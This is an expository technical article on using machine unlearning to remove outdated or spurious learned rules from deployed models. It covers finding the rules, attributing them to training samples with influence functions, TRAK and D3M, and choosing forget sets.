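# Machine unlearning for removing unwanted learned rules from a deployed model

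## What a learned rule is and why it may have to be removed

Machine unlearning removes the effect of chosen training data from a model after training. Most unlearning methods are used to meet requests to delete personal data. They can also be used to correct a model, though this use is less studied. In these cases, a deployed model follows a learned regularity that is wrong or no longer true, and its owners want to remove that regularity without losing the model's other abilities.

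A learned rule is a regularity of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this". A model can follow such a rule even if no one can find it written down inside the model. A decision tree shows its rules as branches, but in a neural network a rule exists only as the combined effect of many parameters. A rule's coverage is the set of samples that satisfy its conditions. An unwanted rule is one that is outdated or contradicts what experts in the field know.

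### How training produces rules nobody wrote

Training starts from $N$ samples, each of which pairs an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and from a model $f_w$ whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers $w$, the weights. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the label. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

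For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Training usually lowers the loss by gradient descent, which *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (Gogineni and Nadimi, 2025) writes as $w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \alpha \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the procedure repeatedly moves the weights the other way, with step size $\alpha$. It doesn't check why a feature goes together with a label, so training tends to build in any regularity that lowers the average loss.

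The following example is invented. A factory inspects 10,000 parts and trains a model to predict which parts are defective.

| Supplier | Parts | Defective | Sound | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| All others | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 | 2% |

A faulty press had processed the 300 defective parts from supplier B. The training data record the supplier of each part but not the press. Suppose for simplicity that the supplier is the model's only feature. If the model predicts a defect probability $p$ for supplier B, the 1,000 parts from that supplier contribute $-\big(300\ln p + 700\ln(1-p)\big)/10{,}000$ to the average loss, which is smallest at $p = 0.30$. For the other suppliers, the best prediction is 0.02. A model that ignored the supplier would do best to predict 4.8% for every part, and its average loss would be 0.193. Using the supplier lowers the loss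 to 0.149, and this reduction is enough for training to produce the rule "if the part comes from supplier B, predict a high risk of defect".

Suppose also that the factory rejects every part with a predicted risk above 10%, which includes every part from supplier B. The factory then repairs the press, and supplier B's parts now fail no more often than anyone else's. The model's weights haven't changed, so the factory keeps rejecting them. About 20 of the next 1,000 parts from supplier B will be defective, so the factory will throw away about 980 good ones. The 300 labels are still correct, because those parts were defective, but the pattern the model learned from them no longer holds.

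Real models learn such rules from images just as readily. Waterbirds is a standard test dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, report that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would label 95% of these images correctly. Each combination of label and background is a group, and a model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. When Lu and Ji trained an ordinary image network on these data, its worst-group accuracy was 11.8%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. When the background didn't match the bird, the network gave the label that fits the background 53.2% of the time, although nobody had told it to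 associate water with waterbirds.

The background is also easier to learn. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026), a paper on unlearning from biased data, describes models as especially good at exploiting such correlations and settling on "shortcuts" that are simpler than the features that cause the label.

### The asthma rule

A well-known example of an unwanted rule comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a multi-institution project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived) of 0.86, compared with 0.77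 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up one weight per feature. Another method, which produces explicit rules, learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which was effective enough to push their risk below average. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher. A hospital that relied on the model to decide on admission would have tended to send asthmatics home, removing the care that made the rule true. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this problem. If the test patients went through the same hospitals as the training patients, following the asthma rule improves the score.

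Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers reasoned that the networks had learned it because the rule-based method had. To fix this, they could have retrained without the asthmatic patients, dropped the asthma feature, or changed the labels of asthmatic patients to reflect the care they had received, although relabeling would have confused care with whether the patient died. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they couldn't tell what other rules the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma rule, but a person could find the asthma weight and change it.

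Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They used a model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each one. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843), and it learned the asthma rule again. It also learned two rules that the earlier project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana added that the neural network of the 1990s had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease are protective. No one knew at the time, because the rule-based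 method had produced no rules about them.

### Three reasons to remove a rule

The asthma rule and the supplier rule are both harmful, and both were learned from correct training labels, but they are different problems. Three reasons for removing a rule are worth separating, because each involves a different fault in the data.

An outdated rule was true when the factory or hospital collected its data, but something has since changed. *Probing then Editing* (Chen, Li and Tang, 2025) lists new batches of raw material, updated production protocols and degrading sensors as such changes in industry, and mentions failure modes that no longer occur as something a maintenance model should forget. A rule can also become outdated when a replacement sensor reads slightly differently, or when a new policy replaces the one behind the decisions the model learned from. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey (Xu,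 Wu and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of customers whose preferences shift. The old labels remain accurate records of the past. Outdated rules are easier to recognise than most because people on site often know what changed and on which day.

A spurious correlation is a link between feature and label that holds in the training data but never reflected what determines the label. Every Waterbirds image is correctly labeled, and the correlation comes only from how often each type of bird appears against each background, so no single image is responsible for it. It is less clear whether the asthma rule belongs here, since asthma really did lead to survival by way of intensive care. But the hospital needed to know a patient's risk before anyone had decided on treatment. For that purpose the link is misleading, and doctors would reject it without looking at the data.

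Other rules come from corrupted data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways this happens. In a poisoning attack, someone turns a few pixels white in a corner of some training images (0.3% of the pixels) and relabels those images as class zero. The model learns "if the white patch is there, predict class zero", and the attacker can then trigger that prediction by adding the patch to an image. In the second case, half the samples in each of two classes, such as cats and dogs, have their labels swapped. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when annotators misread their guidelines. In industrial inspection, the equivalent is a batch of defects with the wrong labels.

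The reason for removing a rule affects what a repair may discard. Corrupted samples teach the model something false, and Goel and colleagues expect a model to improve once their influence is gone. The 300 defective parts from supplier B, however, also provide useful information. In a real factory the data would include measurements of each part, and those 300 make up well over half of all the examples from which the model could learn what a defect looks like.

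### Where machine unlearning came from

The term "machine unlearning" goes back to Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). Researchers had studied how to remove samples from one type of model, the support vector machine, more than a decade earlier under the name "decremental learning". Cao and Yang's motives were privacy, security and usefulness. On security, they cite researchers who made a spam detector class 60% of legitimate mail as spam by sending a spam trap emails containing words that also occur in legitimate mail. Their example for usefulness is a small case of an unwanted rule. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Google's recommendation service then kept sending news about the show to the laboratory member's phone, even after he had deleted the search from his history.

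Their method works because many learning algorithms need only a few sums computed from the training data. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, uses counts of how often each feature occurs with each label. A developer who keeps these counts can subtract one sample's contribution and recompute the model without going through the rest of the data again. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

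The standard definitions have since become more general. If $D$ is the training data and $A$ is the learning algorithm, the original model is $A(D)$. The forget set $D_f$ contains the samples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $D_r$ is the rest of $D$. Exact unlearning produces the model that training without the forget set would have produced. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch on $D_r$, but other methods need less computation because they arrange the training in advance so that only part of it has to be repeated. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model until it resembles one trained without the forget set.

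"Resembles" can be made precise. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the samples, so the comparison is between two probability distributions over models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, cite a common version. An unlearning procedure $U$ qualifies if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D_r)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D)\in R] + \delta$$

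and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero the distributions are identical, and the larger the two numbers, the looser the resemblance.

Privacy soon became the main motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine-learning researchers often read it as covering models trained on those data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed, but it shaped the field. Destroying a whole model because one person out of thousands has withdrawn would be extreme, and retraining for every request would be expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to get the same result as retraining. In the survey *Machine Unlearning* by Li, Zhou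 and colleagues (2024), a person who contributed data normally files a request, and the provider then makes the model forget those data. The survey treats removing harmful and outdated data as a further benefit.

### Privacy requests name samples, experts name rules

A person who withdraws consent specifies exactly which records to remove, so the full forget set is known from the start. Unlearning is complete when the model matches one trained without those records, whether or not its predictions are correct. Cao and Yang measure completeness as the share of inputs on which the unlearned model and a retrained model agree, and they state explicitly that a wrong prediction doesn't count against completeness if both models make it.

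The factory's simple model uses two counts for supplier B, 300 defective parts out of 1,000. If someone asks the factory to forget one of the defective parts, it subtracts one from each count, and the defect rate falls from 30% to 29.9% (299 out of 999). This unlearning is exact and fully meets every privacy standard, but the factory still rejects everything from supplier B.

An expert such as the process engineer knows that the press works again and that supplier B's parts are fine. This knowledge is about a rule and doesn't include a list of samples. The engineer also judges success differently, by whether the predictions for supplier B change, and doesn't care whether the model still bears traces of particular parts.

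Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different problems. They propose "untraining" for reversing the effect of the given samples, and keeping "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour those samples exemplify. In their example, a model that recognises shapes is retrained without two of the circles in its training data. It still recognises circles because plenty of others remain, so untraining is complete even though the behaviour is unchanged. To unlearn circles, the model would have to match one that had never seen any circle, even though the person asking supplied only two. The two problems coincide when the forget set contains every training sample that shows the behaviour.

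It is hard to identify every training sample that taught a model an unwanted rule. Goel and colleagues use the term "corrective unlearning" for removing the harm done by bad samples when only some of them have been identified. They corrupted 1% of a training set, then retrained from scratch without the bad samples they treated as found. Even when that was 80% of them, the harm remained, because the rest were enough to cause it again. So retraining, which privacy research treats as the ideal result, can fail as a correction. Bogen and colleagues object more generally that removal works on discrete pieces of data and cannot target a pattern that a model has drawn from many samples.

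That objection is fair, but someone could still work out which samples support the pattern and act on those. How well this works depends on the rule. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to behaviours for which some well-defined part of the training data can sensibly be left out, and they exclude broad abilities such as detecting edges in an image. "Reject parts from supplier B" is narrow enough to qualify, but the forget set is still debatable. It could be the 300 defective parts, whose labels are true, or all 1,000 parts from the supplier, which would leave the model with no experience of supplier B. Neither choice gives quite the model the factory wants, which is the one it would have trained on parts made after the repair, and no such parts exist when the press restarts.

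## Finding the unwanted rule and the training samples behind it

The factory's engineer could see the supplier rule because the model had a single feature. With a larger model, someone first has to discover that it follows an unwanted rule, then work out which training samples produced the rule. The second step is usually harder.

### Reading rules from the model

Many models for tabular data are ensembles, which combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each branch is a readable rule, but there are too many to read them all. In *RuleExplorer*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined a forest of 200 trees with 7,085 rules, trained on about 520 credit card applications. A model of stock prices contained 81,000 rules.

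The usual remedy is to select a few rules with high fidelity, meaning that together they give the same predictions as the full model on most samples. This selection favours common rules, so it can miss an unwanted rule, which may cover only a handful of samples. RuleExplorer therefore also scores how unusual each rule is. It encodes the conditions of every rule as numbers and fits a logistic regression that predicts a rule's outcome from its conditions. If the regression assigns probability $p$ to the rule's actual outcome, the rule's anomaly score is $1-p$. A rule that approves applicants under conditions where most rules reject them gets a high score. The tool then picks 80 rules that reproduce the model's predictions as well as possible, with a bonus for high anomaly scores. On the credit card data, the 80 rules agreed with the forest on 95% of test applicants.

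A bank account manager and a data scientist used the tool on this forest. The most anomalous rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants with modest incomes. It covered one person, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, and the manager concluded that the label was wrong. The next rule approved people with some debt, a low credit score and a driving licence. Most of the applicants it covered also had an income and no record of default, and 98% of all applicants with those two traits had been approved, so the licence was probably irrelevant. Of the 20 most anomalous rules, the two users traced 16 to spurious correlations and two to label errors.

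A neural network has no explicit rules to read, but one can train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate its predictions and then read the surrogate's rules. High fidelity, meaning that the two models usually agree, is only weak evidence that they use the same rules. In Waterbirds, a network that looks only at the background and a surrogate that looks only at the bird would agree on 95% of the training images, yet the surrogate's rules would not reveal the network's reliance on the background. Measuring fidelity on samples where the suspected rule and the correct rule give different answers is a better test, but it requires already suspecting a particular rule.

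### Attribution maps and SpRAy

People can't interpret conditions on single pixels, so for images researchers use attribution maps, which score each pixel of an image by its contribution to the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation computes these scores by working backwards from the network's score for a class. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. If the water in a picture of a duck gets high scores and the duck gets low ones, the network is using the background.

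A map explains one prediction, and nobody can look through a million of them. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) groups the maps so that a person only has to look at the groups. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, describe the procedure and extend it. Their title refers to a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. SpRAy takes all images of one class and works as follows:

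1. It computes an attribution map for each image.
2. It measures how similar the maps are and records the similarities in a matrix, which describes a network of linked maps.
3. It computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix derived from this network, the graph Laplacian. A group of maps with few links to the rest shows up as an eigenvalue close to zero, so a gap after the first few eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are. The eigenvectors give each map coordinates in which similar maps lie close together.
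4. It clusters the maps by these coordinates, and a person inspects the clusters.

Suppose most maps for a class are bright on the object, but those in one cluster are bright on a watermark in the corner. The model may then have learned an unwanted rule that relies on the watermark, and the maps in that cluster come from images that contain it. Clustering the images themselves might miss this, since images with the same watermark can otherwise look different.

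ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for someone to study the eigenvalues of each. Anders and colleagues therefore rank the classes by how well their clusters separate, comparing the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. A high rank means the network treats some images of a class differently from the rest, which may or may not be a fault. The method is also less suited to a shortcut that dominates a class. In Waterbirds, for example, maps that highlight water would form the normal cluster for waterbirds. A comparison published in 2026 also recorded failures of SpRAy.

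### Where a model in operation has begun to fail

These methods examine what a model has learned, whereas an outdated rule shows itself in recent errors. Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023), in *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, search such errors for if-then descriptions of where a model fails. They assume a model with two classes that gives each sample a score $s$ between −1 and 1 and predicts the positive class when $s$ is above zero. A correction rule $X \to \delta$ means "if the conditions $X$ hold, add $\delta$ to the score". Let $C^{\top}$ be the set of wrong predictions that the correction puts right and $C^{\perp}$ the set of right predictions that it spoils. Two quantities then describe the rule $R$:

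$$\text{supp}(R) = \frac{|C^{\top}|}{n^{\perp}}, \qquad \text{conf}(R) = \frac{|C^{\top}|}{|C^{\top}| + |C^{\perp}|}$$

Here $n^{\perp}$ is the number of errors of the type the correction addresses, which are missed positives if $\delta$ is positive and false alarms if $\delta$ is negative. Support is the share of those errors that the rule fixes, and confidence is the share of changed predictions that become correct.

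The algorithm lists every set of conditions, up to a chosen length, for which some $\delta$ reaches a minimum support and a minimum confidence. The experiments allowed up to five conditions and required at least 5% support and 90% confidence. The search stays manageable because only conditions that occur often among the errors can qualify. When several sets of conditions match exactly the same errors, adding conditions can only exclude samples that the model already gets right, so confidence can't fall. If the longest of these sets misses the confidence limit, the others do too, and the algorithm skips them all.

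Suzuki and colleagues apply each correction to the old training data to find out which failures are new. If the correction's confidence on that data is below 50%, it would have done more harm than good when the model was trained, so something has probably changed since.

In the factory, the correction "if the supplier is B, lower the risk score" changes the prediction for 1,000 new parts and is right for 980 of them, a confidence of 98%. On the old data, it would have accepted 700 sound parts and 300 defective ones, a confidence of 70%. The filter wouldn't report a change, although the defect rate fell from 30% to 2%, because confidence counts a missed defect and a false rejection as equally bad, while the factory rejects any part with a risk above 10%. A factory like this would have to raise the filter's limit or weight the two errors by cost.

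Suzuki and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets. In each, they created ten regions of artificial change by making one class rarer in the training data there. Their algorithm nearly always found more than 100 times as many rules as three competing methods, and its full list matched the ten regions best. That was too many rules to read, so they grouped the rules into clusters and kept one from each. Using 10 clusters for each direction of correction lost too much, but with 50 the summary still beat the best competitor in almost every case. However, a competing method that learns a single tree of corrections tended to do better at correcting predictions directly after a change.

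The search also needs correct labels for recent samples. If a factory scraps rejected parts without inspecting them, it never learns which ones were sound, so the supplier rule's errors stay hidden. Inspecting a small random share of rejected parts would solve this.

### When the expert and the model disagree

Anders and colleagues acknowledge that whether a feature counts as an artifact or as legitimate evidence often depends on what experts expect of the model. But an unexpected rule can be true. The asthma rule matched the hospital records but was unsuitable for deciding on admission. So an expert has to judge both whether the rule holds in reality and whether it suits the decision the model will be used for.

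In the credit card case, the forest's rules rejected everyone with a previous default, although the manager knew that banks approve some of these people. The manager accepted the rules after the data scientist explained that such models normally reject them all and leave disputed cases to staff.

Later data can settle a factual dispute. The stock model predicted rising prices for some bank shares whose attributes other than industry suggested stable prices. Its training data ran from April 2020 to April 2023, and according to the trader who examined it, these banks had been growing during that time. The pattern was absent from test data from May to August 2023. The trader removed the industry attribute and retrained the model, which raised accuracy on bank shares from 48.9% to 51.2%. The gain was small, but the evidence came from prices, which the trader did not control.

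The evidence for the credit card corrections is weaker. The manager changed labels that seemed inconsistent, and after retraining, test accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.2%. But only about 170 of the 500 applicants in the test set were real. The data scientist had added the rest, which were synthetic, and labeled them together with the manager, so much of the gain may just mean that the model's predictions matched the manager's judgments more closely.

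Sometimes a rule can't be tested safely, as when the test would mean sending asthmatics home to see whether they die. The expert can still explain how the rule arose and check what else the explanation implies. If intensive care made asthma look protective, the records should show that asthmatics received more of it than other patients. Without such an explanation or contradicting data, the expert's objection is only a hunch, and removing the rule could reduce accuracy for no benefit. Experts also miss some flaws, so their approval isn't conclusive.

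### The samples a rule covers did not all teach it

Some training samples that meet the rule's conditions weaken the rule, so they don't all belong in the forget set. In the factory, 1,000 parts from supplier B meet the conditions, but the 700 sound ones lowered the predicted risk. If the factory deleted only those 700, the predicted risk for supplier B would rise from 30% to 100%.

The same mistake would be serious with Waterbirds, because the rule "if the background is water, predict waterbird" also covers landbirds on water backgrounds. These are the only training images that contradict the rule, so they are the most important ones to keep.

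All of a neural network's predictions share the same weights, so a sample outside a rule's coverage can strengthen the rule. A sample inside the coverage may have had almost no effect. Sometimes very few samples are responsible for a rule. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes experiments in which networks learned to associate a small pattern with a class after the pattern was added to a few training images of that class.

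Finding the samples that caused the model to learn a rule requires knowing how the model would have turned out without them. Retraining with each sample left out in turn would show each sample's individual effect, but would require $N$ training runs for $N$ samples. Influence functions estimate these effects from the trained model, without retraining.

### Estimating what one sample did

Write $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on training sample $i$ and $\hat w$ for the weights that minimise the average loss $L(w)$ over all $N$ samples. Now change the weight of sample $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

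$$\hat w_\varepsilon = \arg\min_w \; \big[L(w) + \varepsilon\, \ell_i(w)\big]$$

Each sample has weight $1/N$ in the average, so $\varepsilon = -1/N$ deletes sample $i$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$\nabla L(\hat w_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat w_\varepsilon) = 0$$

If the weights move only slightly, a straight-line approximation around $\hat w$ turns the first term into $\nabla L(\hat w) + H(\hat w_\varepsilon - \hat w)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\hat w$, which describes how steeply the average loss curves in each direction. The gradient $\nabla L(\hat w)$ is zero because $\hat w$ is the original minimum. In the second term, $\hat w$ can replace $\hat w_\varepsilon$ with little error. Solving for the change and setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ gives

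$$\hat w_{-i} - \hat w \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat w)$$

where $\hat w_{-i}$ are the weights after training without sample $i$. The change in the model's output for a new input $x$ is then

$$f_{\hat w_{-i}}(x) - f_{\hat w}(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f_{\hat w}(x)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat w)$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ points in the direction that worsens the fit to sample $i$, and deleting the sample shifts the weights that way. The inverse Hessian makes the shift large where the other samples hardly constrain the weights, and small where they do. The gradient of $f$, transposed to a row vector by $\top$, converts the shift into a change in the prediction for $x$.

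The factory can check this by hand, because its model has a single number $p$ for supplier B, currently 0.30. The second derivative of the average loss is $(300/p^2 + 700/(1-p)^2)/N$, or about $4{,}762/N$. The loss for a defective part is $\ell_i = -\ln p$, and its derivative is $-1/p$, or −3.33. The formula predicts that deleting one defective part changes $p$ by $-3.33/4{,}762 = -0.00070$. The exact change, from 300/1,000 to 299/999, is also −0.00070. Deleting a sound part raises $p$ by 0.00030.

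Adding up such estimates for a whole forget set can be very inaccurate. For all 300 defective parts, the sum is −0.21, which implies that the predicted risk would fall to 9%. It would actually fall to zero, because no defective parts from supplier B would remain. The sum underestimates the drop because each deletion makes the remaining defective parts more influential.

### Where the estimate fails for deep networks

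The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deep networks often have more weights than training samples, so some directions are flat, $H$ has no inverse, and many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Training also usually stops before the gradient is zero. The size of $H$ is another obstacle, since a network with ten million weights has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries.

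Practical methods replace the Hessian with something smaller. TRAK, a widely used one from 2023, treats the network as linear in its weights near $\hat w$ and compresses each gradient with a random matrix. In its simplified form, the estimated effect of deleting sample $i$ on the output for $x$ is

$$\ell'_i \;\phi(x)^{\top} \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} \phi_j \phi_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} \phi_i$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the compressed gradient of the output for $x$, $\phi_i$ is the same quantity for training sample $i$, and $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of that sample's loss with respect to the model's output. The sum stands in for $N$ times the Hessian. If the compression leaves 1,000 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert is only 1,000 by 1,000.

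Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, found that the error from TRAK treating the network as linear can be as large as the influence itself, and that strong compression adds substantial error. TRAK's ranking of training samples can therefore differ a lot from the true ranking. It still separates samples with a large influence from samples with a small one, which is most of what finding a forget set requires. The paper's main proofs apply only to models with fewer weights than training samples, which excludes many deep networks.

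Checking an estimate by retraining is also difficult, because two training runs on identical data give different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*) retrained networks on many random subsets of their training data, several times per subset. For the median test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, randomness in training caused 3.43 times as much variance in the output as the choice of subset did. For two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

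Their formula for the resulting distortion implies that, at a ratio of 3.43, even a perfect attribution method would show a correlation of only 0.48 with single retraining runs. Averaging five runs per subset would raise this to 0.77. One retrained image model is therefore weak evidence about whether the suspected samples were responsible. Vary and colleagues can estimate the noise from two runs per subset and correct for it, which reduces the computation needed for such checks by a factor of two to five.

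### Choosing samples by their effect on the worst group

An expert cares more about a whole region of wrong predictions than about any single one. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) applies attribution to groups of predictions. It uses an additive datamodel, a simple function that predicts how a model would behave if trained on a given subset of the data. For a validation sample $z$, each training sample $i$ has a coefficient $\tau(z)_i$, and the sum of the coefficients in the subset predicts how strongly the model will favour the correct label of $z$. D3M estimates these coefficients with TRAK. A negative coefficient means that including sample $i$ lowers the predicted score for the correct label of $z$.

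D3M averages these coefficients over the validation samples in each group $g$, giving $\tau(g)_i$, and combines the groups into one score for each training sample:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{g} e^{\ell_g}\, \tau(g)_i}{\sum_{g} e^{\ell_g}}$$

Here $\ell_g$ is the current model's average loss on group $g$, so groups with higher loss get more weight. For example, if the loss is 1.5 on one group and 0.2 on each of three others, the first group gets 55% of the weight. D3M deletes every sample with a negative score and retrains the model on the rest.

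| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| D3M without group labels | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

In the CelebA tasks, the model judges from a photograph whether a person is young or blond, and gender is the misleading feature. In MultiNLI, it judges how one sentence relates to another, and negation words are the misleading feature. Waterbirds results vary greatly with the training set-up. Ordinary training reached 57.9% here and 11.8% in Lu and Ji's study, so gains from different papers aren't comparable.

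In CelebA-Age, about 40,000 training images fit the misleading pattern and 10,000 go against it. Balancing the two groups by random deletion would discard 30,000 images, whereas D3M corrected the bias by deleting about 10,000 selected images. Many of the lowest-scoring images had wrong labels, such as grey hair recorded as blond.

Jain and colleagues also tried deleting by description, removing five whole subpopulations with very negative average scores, such as young people with grey hair. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was 68.4%, compared with 75.6% when D3M selected images individually. The two deletions differed in extent as well as precision, since D3M removed harmful images from across the dataset, but the result fits the argument that covered samples make a poor forget set.

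The standard version of D3M needs validation samples with known groups. For an unwanted rule, an expert can build such a group from cases where the rule gives the wrong answer. If the rule is outdated, those cases must date from after the change. In the factory example, they would be inspected parts made after the repair. The version without group labels looks for validation samples whose predictions depend on unusual training samples. It isn't fully automatic, because Jain and colleagues chose the relevant pattern for MultiNLI by inspection. Computing the coefficients typically requires training 100 models, each on half the data, so a company that needs only one correction may spend far more on finding the samples than on retraining.

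Later work looks for signals that are easier to compute. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed disturbance to every training input of a finished model and checks whether the prediction changes. The model uses a shared rule for samples that fit the spurious correlation, so their predictions are stable. It has fitted the exceptions one by one, and their predictions change far more often. The check requires two passes through the model per sample and no group labels. Rebalancing the Waterbirds data with the detected samples raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. The method finds the exceptions to a rule, which are the samples to protect, but doesn't measure how much any other sample contributed to the rule.

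Some convenient scores fail to identify the samples behind an unwanted rule. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found that widely used measures of a sample's importance or difficulty depend largely on spurious features. They score spurious and non-spurious features separately, and report better results than leading debiasing methods with as little as 10% of the training data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses influence estimates to weight samples rather than delete them.

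### From unwanted predictions to a forget set

D3M improves accuracy on groups. An expert may instead have a list of predictions that must change and another list that must stay as they are. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, turn this into a formal search. Let $M_D$ be the model trained on data $D$, and $M_{D\setminus D_f}$ the model retrained without the forget set $D_f$. The unwanted set $D_u$ holds inputs whose predictions must change, and the wanted set $D_w$ holds inputs whose predictions should survive. Neither has to come from the training data. The task is to find

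$$D_f^{*} = \arg\max_{D_f \subseteq D} \; \sigma\big(M_D, M_{D\setminus D_f}, D_w\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|M_{D\setminus D_f}(u) - M_D(u)\big| \ge T \;\text{ for all } u \in D_u$$

The function $\sigma$ measures how similar the two models' predictions are on the wanted set, and $T$ is the smallest change that counts as forgetting. In classification, any change in the predicted class is enough. For the factory, $D_u$ would contain sound parts from supplier B made after the repair, and $D_w$ would contain parts that the model already judges correctly.

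An exhaustive search would have to retrain the model for every possible subset. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They show that any method that solves it could also solve the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

They then relate it to another known problem, red-blue set cover. There one has blue elements, red elements and a collection of sets, and must choose sets that cover every blue element and as few red ones as possible. Here the unwanted inputs are blue and the wanted inputs are red. Deleting training samples "covers" an input if it changes the prediction for that input. To avoid retraining, the algorithm replaces actual changes with an impact score $\alpha(t,z)$, an estimate of how much training sample $t$ contributes to the prediction for input $z$. With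 $b_t = 1$ if sample $t$ goes into the forget set and 0 otherwise, the algorithm solves

$$\min_{b} \sum_{t \in D}\sum_{w \in D_w} b_t\,\alpha(t,w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t\in D} b_t\,\alpha(t,u) \ge T \;\text{ for all } u \in D_u$$

Standard integer programming software can handle this. $T$ now applies to summed impact scores and has no natural value, so D'Angelo and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 50. The impact scores come from representer points, a method that splits a prediction into one contribution per training sample. These contributions describe the existing model, so adding them up carries the same risk as adding up influence estimates.

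The experiments used three versions of the CIFAR photographs and a dataset of about 4,900 wines. After retraining without the chosen samples, D'Angelo and colleagues measured the share of unwanted predictions that had changed and the share of wanted predictions that had stayed the same. The table gives the mean of the two shares, with the best result from four simpler methods in brackets. One of those methods deletes the training samples most similar to the unwanted inputs, and the other three use the same impact scores in cruder ways.

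| Dataset | One class unwanted, other classes wanted | One class unwanted, all classes wanted | Several classes unwanted, several others wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.982 (0.655) | 0.802 (0.661) | 0.869 (0.579) |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.986 (0.843) | 0.850 (0.823) | 0.945 (0.752) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.968 (0.902) | 0.988 (0.926) | 0.998 (0.800) |
| Wine | 0.920 (0.855) | 0.744 (0.797) | 0.801 (0.921) |

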